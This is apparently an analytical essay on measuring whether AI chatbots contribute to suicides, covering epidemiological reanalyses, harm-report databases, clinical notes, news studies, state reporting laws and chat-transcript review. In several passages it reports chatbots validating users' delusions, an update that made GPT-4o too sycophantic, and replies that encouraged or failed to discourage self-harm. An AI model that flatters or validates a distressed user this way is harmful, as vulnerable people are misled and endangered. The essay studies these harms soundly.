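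In *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) analysed monthly US suicides from January 2013 to December 2017 in three age groups. Among 10- to 17-year-olds, the rate in April 2017 was 28.9% higher than expected from the trend and season (95% confidence interval 9% to 53%). Courthouse News reported that 190 people in that age group died by suicide that month. Suicides in the older groups did not change significantly, nor did homicides, which the researchers included because a general rise in violence or hardship might affect both. They used a separate forecasting method to estimate that there were 195 extra suicides among 10- to 17-year-olds by the end of the year, with an interval from 168 to 222.

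That interval is too narrow. The figure of 195 is the difference between about 1,350 recorded deaths and a forecast of about 1,150, and chance could move the recorded number by about 70 either way even if the forecast were perfect. The interval instead matches what chance would produce if 195 were itself a count of deaths. Still, 195 is well beyond 70, so chance is not the main reason to doubt the result.

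The details don't fit contagion well. Bridge and colleagues expected girls to be more affected because the main character is a girl, but the April rise was statistically significant only among boys (35%, compared with 15% among girls). Suicides were also already above the forecast in March, although the series came out on the last day of that month.

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, used the same 60 months of data but first removed the long-term trend, and then the tendency of each month to resemble the ones just before it. The April rise among boys remained but was no larger than the March rise, and there was no significant rise over the next three months. Girls had a small, non-significant rise only in April, which he finds more consistent with contagion than the pattern among boys. He also suggests that the series may have helped some girls and harmed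 others, in which case a monthly total would show only the net effect.

The two analyses differ mainly in their assumptions about what would have happened in 2017 without the series. Suicide among teenagers had been rising since 2008, and among boys aged 15 to 19 it rose by 20% from 2016 to 2017. Bridge and colleagues' forecast for 2017 was nearly flat, so they attributed that year's rise to the series. Romer's trend curves upwards, so he attributed much of the same rise to an increase already under way. But he fitted the trend to all 60 months, including the nine after the release, so if the series did cause deaths throughout 2017, his trend would include some of those deaths.

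Bridge and colleagues replied that promotion could explain the increase in March, since Netflix began showing a trailer on March 1. In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), Romer objects that this would mean the trailer had as much effect as the series, which is more than contagion researchers would propose. I find his objection persuasive for the increase in March, but it does not explain the one in April.

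Other studies had mixed results. Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, also found a rise confined to young people, but with signs that it was larger among young women than young men. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a 2023 review, describes a study in Ontario that found 264 suicides among people under 30 in the nine months after the release, 40 more than expected. Chance alone could account for an excess of about 32. The review also covers a later analysis by Romer, who again found no effect on young Americans after adjusting for season and trend, and attributed the rise among boys to the time of year.

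Researchers still disagree about whether there was any effect, despite an exact release date, a huge audience and complete death records. For chatbots, they would have no comparable date and would have to make the same kind of guess about the trend over a much longer period.

### Searches for pro-suicide websites

Websites that encourage suicide, or host forums that do, are a closer parallel to a harmful chatbot than a television series is. *Association Between Prosuicide Website Searches Through Google and Suicide Death* (Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues, 2024) compared how often Americans searched for the names of such sites each month from 2010 to 2021 with the number of suicides in that month and the next three. The data covered 71,961 deaths at ages 10 to 24 and 362,344 at ages 25 to 64.

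Among the older group, suicides were 10% higher in the month after searches reached 9 per 10 million than after a month with none (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%). That would be about 250 extra deaths in a month. Among the younger group, searches had no significant link with total suicides, but suicides by some methods rose with searches and suicides by one method fell. The researchers think this reflects what people recommend to one another on the sites.

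Searches may rise simply because more people are suicidal. To check, Kelsall and colleagues repeated the analysis with general searches about suicide. These searches mostly had either no link or a negative link with deaths, which is some evidence that the sites themselves matter.

The choice of model matters at least as much. The main model adjusted for season and population size but, as the paper describes it, had no term for the long-term trend. Suicide rates were higher in 2021 than in 2010, so if searches also rose over that period, the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. The researchers also tried a model that removes long-term trends. For adults, the association disappeared. For young people, there was now a positive association with total suicides in the same month, where the main model had shown no association.

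The study also risks the ecological fallacy, because Google's data do not include the age or sex of the person searching, or whether that person died. All the searches in a month with many suicides could have come from worried parents and journalists. The researchers removed four search peaks for roughly this reason, since they coincided with events such as a prominent news article. I think removing them was reasonable, but a real effect would also be easiest to separate from a slow trend during sudden peaks.

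A similar study could compare suicides with monthly chatbot use. But chatbot use has risen almost continuously, so any effect would be even harder to separate from the underlying trend in suicides.

### Suicide rates since ChatGPT appeared

The number of US suicides peaked at 49,476 in 2022, according to KFF, and was about 1% lower in 2024. Newsday reported that experts found it hard to say why the number had fallen or whether the decline would last.

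Suicide trends among young people, who use chatbots most, have been better than the national total suggests. In *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group*, Stone, Cammack and Carbone report that the rate at ages 10 to 24 fell after rising 62% between 2007 and 2021. The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining* reports that the fall continued to 2024 and was mostly among boys and young men, with no significant change among girls. At ages 15 to 34, the rate fell from 15.9 per 100,000 in 2023 to 15.2 in 2024, according to AFSP's *National suicide rate remains stable*.

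Hospital data extend a year later. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, found that suspected attempts at ages 12 to 17 fell from 99.6 per 10,000 emergency visits in 2021 to 73.3 in 2024, then rose to 78.9 in 2025. Most of the 2025 rise comes from a fall in teenagers' visits for other reasons, so it isn't evidence of a chatbot effect. The number of suspected attempts rose by only 2%. Among people aged 55 to 64, the share of visits for suspected attempts was 15% higher in 2025 than in 2021, but most of that increase had happened by 2022, before many people had used ChatGPT.

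### The 988 hotline

In July 2022 the United States replaced the ten-digit number of its national crisis line with 988 and spent heavily on staffing it. In April 2026 Vishal Patel, a clinical fellow at Harvard Medical School, and two colleagues compared youth suicides since then with a forecast based on death records going back to 1999. They forecast 39,901 suicides at ages 15 to 34 between July 2022 and December 2024. The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 (11%) fewer (AJMC, *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths*, 2026).

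Shastri's *Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years* (2026) found a rate 11% below a forecast, though its title suggests that the rate itself fell by 11%. The forecast relied on two decades in which youth suicide mostly rose. If it continued that rise for too long, any levelling-off would look like lives saved. Romer made the opposite complaint about the "13 Reasons Why" forecast.

Patel and colleagues made several checks. Suicides were 18.2% below forecast in the ten states where answered calls grew most (by 146%), and 10.6% below in the ten where calls grew least (by 24%). Among people over 65, who use the line less, suicides were 4.5% below forecast. Deaths from cancer did not change significantly, and there was no comparable fall in suicides among young people in England, which had no similar new line.

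The comparison between states supports some effect, but perhaps a smaller one than 11%. A straight line through the two groups implies that a state with no growth in calls would still have been about 9% below forecast. Better staffing could have saved lives even where calls barely grew, but the same pattern would appear if the forecast overestimated the trend. States with high uptake may also have invested more in prevention generally, as Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who studies mental health policy at Syracuse University, points out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*.

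OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after the 988 hotline launched. Ueda-Ballmer also surveyed adults under 50 and found that far more of them named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support. If the same forecast started at ChatGPT's release, young people's suicides would probably fall well below it, and someone could conclude that ChatGPT had saved thousands of lives. The English figures count against that conclusion, because young people in England had ChatGPT too.

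These figures do not show that ChatGPT was harmless. Suicides among young Americans were 4,372 (11%) below forecast in those two and a half years. If ChatGPT had caused a net 500 of the suicides that did occur, the shortfall without it would have been 4,872 (12%).

The same reasoning applies to any falling rate. About 14,000 Americans aged 15 to 34 die by suicide each year. If chatbots had caused a net 500 of those deaths in 2024 and none the year before, the rate would have fallen from 15.9 to about 14.7 without them, instead of to 15.2. Someone who saw only the actual decline could not tell that it would have been larger. A rising rate would be just as hard to interpret, since the 62% rise among young people happened before ChatGPT existed. To blame chatbots for a new rise, researchers would need to show at least that it was concentrated among chatbot users and that the causes of the earlier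 rise had not returned.

### Searching the investigators' notes

Death certificates don't record what the person had been doing online, but investigators' notes sometimes do. The US National Violent Death Reporting System combines death certificates with reports from police and from coroners or medical examiners, and its staff write a short account of the circumstances of each death. Researchers with access could search those accounts for "ChatGPT", "Character.AI", "chatbot" and similar words.

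In England and Wales, a coroner holds an inquest into each suspected suicide. Coroners who think someone should act to prevent further deaths must write a report, and most of these reports are public. They often contain more detail about what went wrong than an American summary does, but they cover only a minority of suicides. A coroner who did not think a chatbot mattered would also have little reason to mention it.

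Nobody appears to have published a count of chatbot mentions from either source by December 2026. Such a count would take little work and would not depend on publicity, but it would miss deaths in which no one read the person's chats. It might also rise quickly only because investigators had read about the lawsuits and started to check. Counting mentions of search engines and social media in the same accounts would help show whether investigators were becoming more interested in phones generally, but not whether they were becoming more interested in chatbots in particular.

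A better version would choose suicides at random and have investigators examine each person's chatbot accounts, where the law and the family allow it. If 10% of a sample of 1,000 had discussed suicide with a chatbot in their last month, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points, or roughly 4,000 to 5,800 such deaths a year in the United States. The chatbot would not have caused all of these deaths, but researchers could use the 1,000 sampled suicides as the cases in a case-control study.

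## What can reports of harm and clinical records show?

Nobody has yet examined the chatbot accounts of a random sample of people who died by suicide. Most known cases come from people who chose to report them, such as a mother filling in a web form, a psychiatrist writing a note or a journalist covering a lawsuit. Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports for decades because the trials run before a drug goes on sale are too small to reveal its rarest side effects.

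### From report to signal

Doctors and patients who suspect that a drug did harm send reports to the regulator, which collects them in a database. Analysts search the database for safety signals, meaning patterns that justify investigation but do not establish cause. When they find one, the regulator investigates with stronger methods, such as a case-control study, and may then add a warning or take the drug off the market.

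The discovery that DES caused cancer followed a similar path, but without a database. Seven young women at one hospital had a very rare cancer, and this signal led Herbst to investigate by comparing 40 mothers. Suicides linked to chatbots can't stand out in the same way, because roughly 2,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide every week even if ChatGPT had no effect.

Analysts rarely know how many cases went unreported, so they cannot calculate a risk from the reports and instead compare them with one another. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of one product's reports that concern a particular harm, divided by the corresponding share for all other products. In this invented example, people have sent in 1,000 reports of harm linked to chatbots.

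| | Reports about suicide | Other reports | All reports | Share about suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 740 | 800 | 7.5% |

0.20 ÷ 0.075 ≈ 2.7

Chance would rarely produce a ratio this high from so many reports (the 95% confidence interval is 1.8 to 3.9). Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio of 2 or more counts as a signal if there are at least three reports and chance is unlikely to explain it, so an analyst would investigate chatbot A.

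The analyst can do all this without knowing how many people use each chatbot. If A's users doubled and every kind of report about A doubled too, the ratio would still be 2.7.

### How the ratio can mislead

Publicity alone could produce the same figure. Suppose suicides originally made up 7.5% of A's reports (13 of 173), the same share as for other chatbots. Then a lawsuit against A's maker gets into the news, and 27 families who lost someone to suicide months earlier read that person's chats and each send in a report. A now has 40 suicides among 200 reports, or 20%, and a ratio of 2.7, although nobody else has died.

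The ratio also depends on complaints unrelated to suicide. If A's maker fixes a fault that had caused 80 of the 160 other reports, suicides make up 40 of the remaining 120 reports and the ratio rises to 4.4, so A looks more dangerous even though it has become safer.

Without the number of users, nobody can tell whether a high ratio means a high risk. If A has 500 million users and the other chatbots have 100 million between them, A has 0.08 suicide reports per million users and the others have 0.6. A's reporting rate is then less than a seventh of theirs, despite its ratio of 2.7. If A has only 50 million users, its rate is 0.8 per million, which is higher than theirs. These are rates of reporting, and the rates of suicide could be quite different.

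When one product dominates the market, "all other chatbots" may consist mostly of companion apps, whose users may be lonelier or younger than people who use chatbots for office work. The dominant product could then have a low ratio only because the comparison group has so many vulnerable users.

Finally, the ratio misses any harm that all chatbots share. If every chatbot doubled the risk of suicide, each one's ratio could stay close to 1. Drug regulators have less trouble with this because their databases cover thousands of unrelated drugs. A chatbot database would need reports about other products, perhaps search engines or social media, for comparison.

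### Reports from users and relatives

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that AI has harmed them or someone close to them, collects accounts through a form on its website. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the 237 responses submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. They discarded 52 that were duplicates, inappropriate or lacking in detail, which left 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of clinicians coded what each account described, and a third clinician settled disagreements.

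The clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. More than half of all accounts mentioned social isolation, and about a sixth mentioned a lost job. Eleven mentioned suicidal thoughts and four described a death by suicide. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months in the 64 accounts that included it.

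ChatGPT appeared in 68% of the accounts, close to its 71% share of generative AI web traffic. We would expect roughly this result if all chatbots were equally harmful, but also if none of them caused harm.

The questions on the form probably influenced some of the results. The form had a direct question for relatives about whether the person had described the AI as conscious, alive or real, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the delusions (47 of 102). It had no question for relatives about earlier mental illness, and only 9% of their accounts mention a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of users' own accounts. The overall figure of 32% is therefore almost certainly too low, and it doesn't show that two-thirds of these people were well before they used a chatbot.

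How much did the clinicians agree when they read the same account? Simple percentages exaggerate agreement, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa was 1.00 for whether the person had died by suicide. For whether the chatbot had encouraged harm, the raters agreed on 83.8% of the accounts, but chance would have produced agreement on about 71%, so kappa was only 0.44. Kappa was 0.35 for whether the person had become mentally ill for the first time.

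The clinicians could agree that someone had died but often disagreed about the details that would help explain the death. They had only brief accounts written from memory. People who fill in a form about a chatbot also usually already believe that it did harm.

Among the 86 accounts that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that chatbot use was growing, and that OpenAI admitted in April that an update had made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, too sycophantic. The survey's timing could also explain the cluster. The form opened on 7 August 2025, and symptoms lasted a median of four months. Counting back four months from the first and last responses gives early April to early October, which nearly matches the cluster. If people were reporting recent harm, the dates would have followed much the same pattern whatever model they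 had used.

Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection, which seems right. Researchers can learn from the accounts what to look for, such as long use, lost sleep and a growing belief that the AI is conscious, and chatbot testers can build those features into simulated conversations. But researchers cannot calculate a suicide rate from the four deaths, because nobody knows how many users the 185 accounts represent. They also cannot establish cause from the accounts, because people who used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm had no reason to fill in the form.

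### Notes written by clinicians

A Danish study, described in Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026), searched medical records instead of relying on volunteers. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues, Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen, had access to more than ten million clinical notes. The notes covered nearly 54,000 patients whom the psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region treated between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings generated by ChatGPT.

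Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen independently read 181 notes about 126 patients and discussed any they disagreed about. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The most common problem was worse delusions, in 11 patients. In six patients, suicidal thoughts seemed to have worsened or the patient had consulted a chatbot about self-harm. Another five had used a chatbot in ways that aggravated an eating disorder.

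The researchers also counted apparent benefits. Thirty-two patients had used a chatbot constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 had used one for practical tasks. A website for reporting harm would not have received these accounts.

Neither of the two obvious ways to calculate a rate from the 38 patients works. Dividing by all 54,000 patients gives 0.07%, but this counts patients as unharmed whenever their notes don't mention a chatbot. Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes do mention one gives 30%, which is probably much too high because clinicians have more reason to record chatbot use when it worries them.

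The number of Danish patients who used chatbots is unknown. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of psychotherapy patients in Germany, reports that 25% to 50% of people in earlier surveys used chatbots for their mental health, but that few such estimates exist for patients. If even 10% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, that would be 5,400 people, and the notes would have mentioned chatbot use for only one in 43 of them.

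In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that most harm goes unrecorded, but so does most benefit, because few patients would tell a psychiatrist that ChatGPT had helped them. The number of notes describing possible harm rose clearly over the period, but he attributes this partly to greater awareness among staff, so the study can't show whether harm became more common.

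The study can't establish cause either. All of these patients already had psychiatric problems, and the researchers accept that some might have got worse anyway. A patient with paranoid delusions may tell a chatbot about them, just as another patient would tell a neighbour.

Still, clinical notes have an advantage over web forms and news stories because they often describe how the person was doing before the chatbot came up. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, shows how a full history can change the conclusion. The chatbot had supported the patient's delusions, and someone who saw only the chats might have blamed it for the illness. The clinicians concluded that it was one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

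If the Danish service asked every new patient about chatbot use and recorded the answers in a standard way, researchers could follow users and non-users and compare their outcomes. They can't make that comparison from the existing notes, because a patient whose notes never mention a chatbot may still use one regularly.

### Stories in the news

Most public knowledge about these deaths comes from news stories. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 articles found through Google News, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 separate cases. Of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome, 35 were about a death by suicide.

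The paper's summary describes the 61 as cases, but there were only 36 cases, so the 61 must be articles. A death that ten newspapers covered would count ten times, so the count of 35 deaths does not mean that 35 people died.

Most of the articles gave little information for judging whether the chatbot caused the harm. In 34 of the 61, the main evidence was chat logs or screenshots, while only one relied on police or medical documents. More than half of the 71 did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness. Only four mentioned any explanation other than the chatbot. Journalists were fairly careful, using "alleged" much more often than "caused", but readers who see only one possible explanation will probably believe it.

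Lawsuits also affect which cases become news. The researchers recorded information about legal action for 45 articles, and 42 of those mentioned a lawsuit. A complaint gives reporters names, dates and transcripts that they may not be able to get from a family that never sues.

The articles also provide a real example of a misleading reporting ratio. Suicide was the outcome in 8 of the 10 articles about Character.AI and 27 of the 51 about ChatGPT, which gives Character.AI a ratio of about 1.5. But all ten Character.AI articles were about minors, and 19 of the 21 articles about minors described a death. Chung and colleagues' figures imply that the comparison reverses among articles about minors, where the outcome was fatal in 8 of 10 for Character.AI and in all 11 for ChatGPT. Neither comparison shows which product is more dangerous, because journalists rarely write about a teenager who became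 depressed and recovered.

The review is good evidence of what the public has read about chatbots and suicide. It also gives investigators a list of cases to examine, although other kinds of cases will be missing. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the number of users and cannot estimate risk.

### Counting incidents

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two public databases that try to keep a permanent record of harm from AI. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. It held 1,460 incidents when the paper was written. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor in which language models sort news stories into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant items. The monitor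 held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

A death has to pass six filters before it appears in either database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it, and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, only 1 in 64 would get through. Deaths are more likely to get through than slower or less dramatic harms, especially when the victim spoke English and the family can attract attention.

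The OECD monitor can also overcount by recording one event many times. It groups stories that appear within four days of each other, so an article published a week later may become a new incident. It also includes composite stories, which describe a general pattern instead of one event. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is an entry about news coverage of the Danish study. It counts the findings as an incident on the grounds that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides, although the Danish researchers had stressed that they had not shown a causal link.

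Mengesha and colleagues propose turning such records into countable cases by first asking a question that specifies who is at risk, what they are exposed to, what counts as harm and over what period. In their example, they asked in how many conversations per year about suicidal thoughts or self-harm a chatbot encouraged a US user or failed to discourage them.

The OECD monitor seemed to contain 8 matching incidents in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, only one case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. Freedenthal's list of publicly reported deaths had reached 11 by December 2025. That list also covers other countries and earlier years, but the gap suggests that a database can contain dozens of duplicates and still miss cases that were in the news.

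The AI Incident Database was even harder to use for counting harm. A language model found 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Two composite entries accounted for nearly all of these instances, and one of them was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Only six of the 12 entries were about individual people, and three described safety tests in which no user was at risk.

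Because the databases captured so little, Mengesha and colleagues instead estimated the number of relevant conversations by applying OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users a week to all US chatbot users. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They used OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations to estimate that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. That implies 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

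By this estimate, the number of bad conversations rose by about two-thirds, while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. The framework labels this combination "mitigating", with a probability of 59%. Separating the two trends is useful because the count can rise with the number of users even if chatbots are not becoming more dangerous.

The apparent improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's test scores, because dividing bad conversations by all conversations cancels out the number of users and leaves an average of those scores. The tests used especially challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. Other companies' chatbots may have improved more or less than OpenAI's. The estimate also can't be used to count deaths, because most people who receive a bad reply survive and some people die even after a good one.

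### What companies have to report

Several legislatures have begun to make some of this reporting compulsory. Their laws differ in what they require and who gets the information.

| Law | What gets reported | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals a year, and the company's protocols | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Number of crisis referrals a year, and the company's protocols | Anyone who visits the company's website |
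| California SB 1119 | Complaints from the public, and independent audits | The state's Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities |

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. From July 2027, companies must report annually how many times they referred users to a crisis service. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and how they stop the chatbot from producing harmful replies about suicide. They do not have to report deaths, attempts or the number of users.

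The referral count will be hard to interpret. It could double because the company gained users, because more of them became suicidal, because its classifier became more sensitive, or because the chatbot began repeating the hotline number to the same person. An annual total also can't show whether anything changed when the company released a new model mid-year.

An earlier version would have been more informative. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, it would have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often a chatbot brought up suicide itself. The California State Assembly also described regular audits by outside parties. Counting how often a chatbot brought up suicide would have measured something the chatbot did, but the count would have needed a careful definition. People trying to help someone in distress are normally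 advised to ask directly about suicide, and without such a definition the total would not have distinguished chatbots that asked from chatbots that encouraged it.

Other states have mostly followed California's approach. Companies in Oregon must post their referral counts by 31 December each year, according to Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*. Miller Nash's *Oregon's new AI companion law* adds that companies must explain how clinical best practice guides their replies when a user still expresses suicidal thoughts after a referral. Washington also requires publication online. Both laws take effect in January 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Since no state agency collects the figures, researchers who want to compare companies will have to gather them from each company's website.

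*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reviews the companion bot laws that states had passed by September 2026. All 12 require companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, but the common duties listed in the review do not include reporting users' deaths.

California's SB 1119 could come closer to a drug regulator's system. Its supporters named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 as part of a package on children's internet use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). According to the California State Senate, it includes an incident reporting mechanism overseen by the Attorney General. In a version from mid-2026, the California Legislature describes this mechanism as a way for consumers to submit complaints.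 That version also provides for an annual public report from 2028 and gives qualified researchers access to anonymised, aggregated audit data.

The complaints could produce a signal if the form records the product, model version, dates of use and outcome, because analysts could then calculate reporting ratios for minors. If the form has only a free-text box, they will face the same problems as the clinicians who coded the Human Line Project's accounts. The audit data would not solve this, because researchers can't match an aggregated total to a death certificate.

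California's chatbot law may help more before a death than after one. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that from July 2027 a company must document the foreseeable risks to children before it launches or substantially changes a companion chatbot. If investigators later find a cluster of complaints about one version, they could check what the company had tested and changed.

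Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act include those that directly or indirectly lead to someone's death. Mengesha and colleagues explain that companies behind "high-risk" systems must report such incidents to national authorities, while companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the AI Office. The second duty is more relevant to a product like ChatGPT. It does not apply to a business that only builds an app on another company's model, so some companion apps may fall under neither duty.

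A company would file a European report about a suicide only if it knew that a user had died and accepted that its chatbot may have contributed. Companies usually don't know which users have died, and those that try hardest to find out would report the most deaths and might look the most dangerous. The authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports, so a pattern across several companies could easily go unnoticed.

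SB 53 and the RAISE Act are of little use for detecting suicides linked to chatbots. They apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models, and one person's suicide falls far below their threshold for catastrophic harm.

### Could a drug-safety scheme cover chatbots?

The UK's Yellow Card scheme lets patients and health workers report suspected side effects of medicines to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, suggest adapting it to cover mental health harms from AI. They argue that clinicians see the patients but know little about the models, companies have the conversations but lack clinical expertise, and regulators can act but have no signal of harm. Under their proposal, clinicians would report cases through a shared system, researchers and companies would look for the mechanism and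 change the model, and regulators would check that the change had worked.

A system for reporting harm to regulators would be a clear improvement on news stories. A standard form could ask about earlier mental illness, which most of the articles did not report, and for details of drug use and recent stresses. Families without a lawyer could also file reports. If reports named the model version, regulators could compare versions of the same chatbot. News about a lawsuit would distort this comparison less than one between companies, because it might increase reports about every version from the same company.

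The scheme would need an agreed definition of a case. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people already use "AI psychosis" as slang for anything from a chatbot's mistakes to ordinary heavy use. Someone who reads about "AI psychosis" may also come to see an earlier breakdown as a case of it, and so may their psychiatrist. Publicity would then change the content of the reports as well as their number.

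Even with a very successful reporting scheme, an increase in suicides would be hard to detect from the number of reports. If families and doctors began to report 11% instead of 10% of the deaths that follow a chatbot conversation about suicide, the number of reports would rise by a tenth, just as it would if deaths had risen by a tenth.

Privacy is a serious objection. A useful report about a suicide might include months of intimate conversation, some of it about friends and relatives who never agreed to share anything. Au Yeung and colleagues raise the possibility of secure conversation logs that investigators could consult after a death, like an aircraft's flight recorder, but accept that these would have to be weighed against confidentiality. If users knew that a regulator might read their chats, some who confide only in a chatbot might stop confiding in anyone.

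SB 243 protects privacy by banning identifiers and personal information from companies' reports, so no one can use the reports to check whether people the chatbot referred to a crisis line later died. A regulator could instead receive identifiable reports in confidence and publish only totals. That would make follow-up possible but would create a database of suicidal people that hackers, insurers or employers might want.

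The cost could also be considerable. In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations expected "major costs annually" for a public report on companies' audits, which does not require anyone to investigate a death. Investigating even one death properly would mean obtaining the transcripts and medical records and interviewing the family. Au Yeung and colleagues' cheapest suggestion is that clinicians routinely ask patients with new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour which chatbots they use, how often, and whether they use them at night, just as they already ask about alcohol and drugs. These questions would take only a few minutes per patient.

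## What can the chat transcripts show about a single death?

After most suicides, investigators reconstruct the person's last months from medical files and relatives' memories. A chat log contains the person's own words and every reply from the chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg's log with ChatGPT was nearly 1,800 pages long. According to NPR, her family learned of it only months after her death, when her best friend asked to see her laptop.

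A chat log can show fairly directly what a chatbot did, such as whether it encouraged someone or gave them a crisis number, but reviewers have to infer what the person would have done if the chatbot had replied differently. A structured reading of the logs, called a transcript review, makes that inference less arbitrary.

### Reviewing a log step by step

Reviewers start by getting the complete log, preferably as the company's own export. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people in many file formats. ChatGPT's standard export gave the time of each message and the model that wrote each reply, but PDFs had no timestamps. For nine people, the researchers could not tell which model had replied.

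Even a full export needs interpretation. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, because a user who edits a message or asks for a new reply starts a new branch. Moore and colleagues followed one branch and left out hidden messages, which users never see but which can influence the replies. After a death, reviewers should keep every branch and the hidden messages, since a reply that the person read and then replaced may still have affected them. Reviewers also need the memory settings, because if the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations, a strange reply may depend on something the person wrote months before.

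The person's own devices can show whether the transcripts are missing anything. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) looks at the traces that ChatGPT's desktop app leaves on a computer. Some people run a model entirely on their own machine, so no company has a copy of their chats. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) found that LM Studio, a program for running models locally, saves each chat with its timestamps, model and settings until someone deletes the file.

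The next step is a timeline that sets the messages beside medical appointments, changes in medication, arguments, bad news and nights without sleep. Outside records can fill gaps in the log. For example, ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Rottenberg, but NPR could not establish whether she contacted it. Her phone records might show whether she did.

The timeline should also include changes to the chatbot. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025. His parents allege that OpenAI weakened ChatGPT's suicide safeguards in May 2024 and again in February 2025, according to *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a summary of their amended complaint. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, so his log could show a before-and-after difference only for the February change. If ChatGPT's answers to similar messages got worse after February, that would be some evidence that the change mattered.

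Dates should come from the chat log, because press accounts can get them wrong. PolitiFact's Tuquero (2025) places one of Adam Raine's last conversations both five days and one day before his death, and MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) gives the wrong year for his death.

Then at least two raters independently code each message, using a list of codes fixed in advance. A good list covers more than whether a reply mentioned a hotline. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) audited how chatbots respond when a suicidal user turns down help. Besides hotline mentions, it coded how specific the referral was, whether the chatbot pressed the user to seek outside help, whether it asked about safety, and whether it offered itself as the support instead. The audit used an AI model to code the replies and analysed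 only codes with substantial agreement between the model and a human.

Raters should not know whether the person died. That may be impossible in a famous case, but reviewers can remove names, cut the final days and mix the transcript with others from people who survived. They can also have raters read the transcript in order and, at fixed points, record how much danger they think the person is in before reading on.

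After coding the transcript, reviewers look for turns where the risk seems to have changed, such as the first mention of a plan, or a decision to tell someone or to keep quiet. A chatbot's reply deserves the most attention if the person was undecided before it and then did what it suggested.

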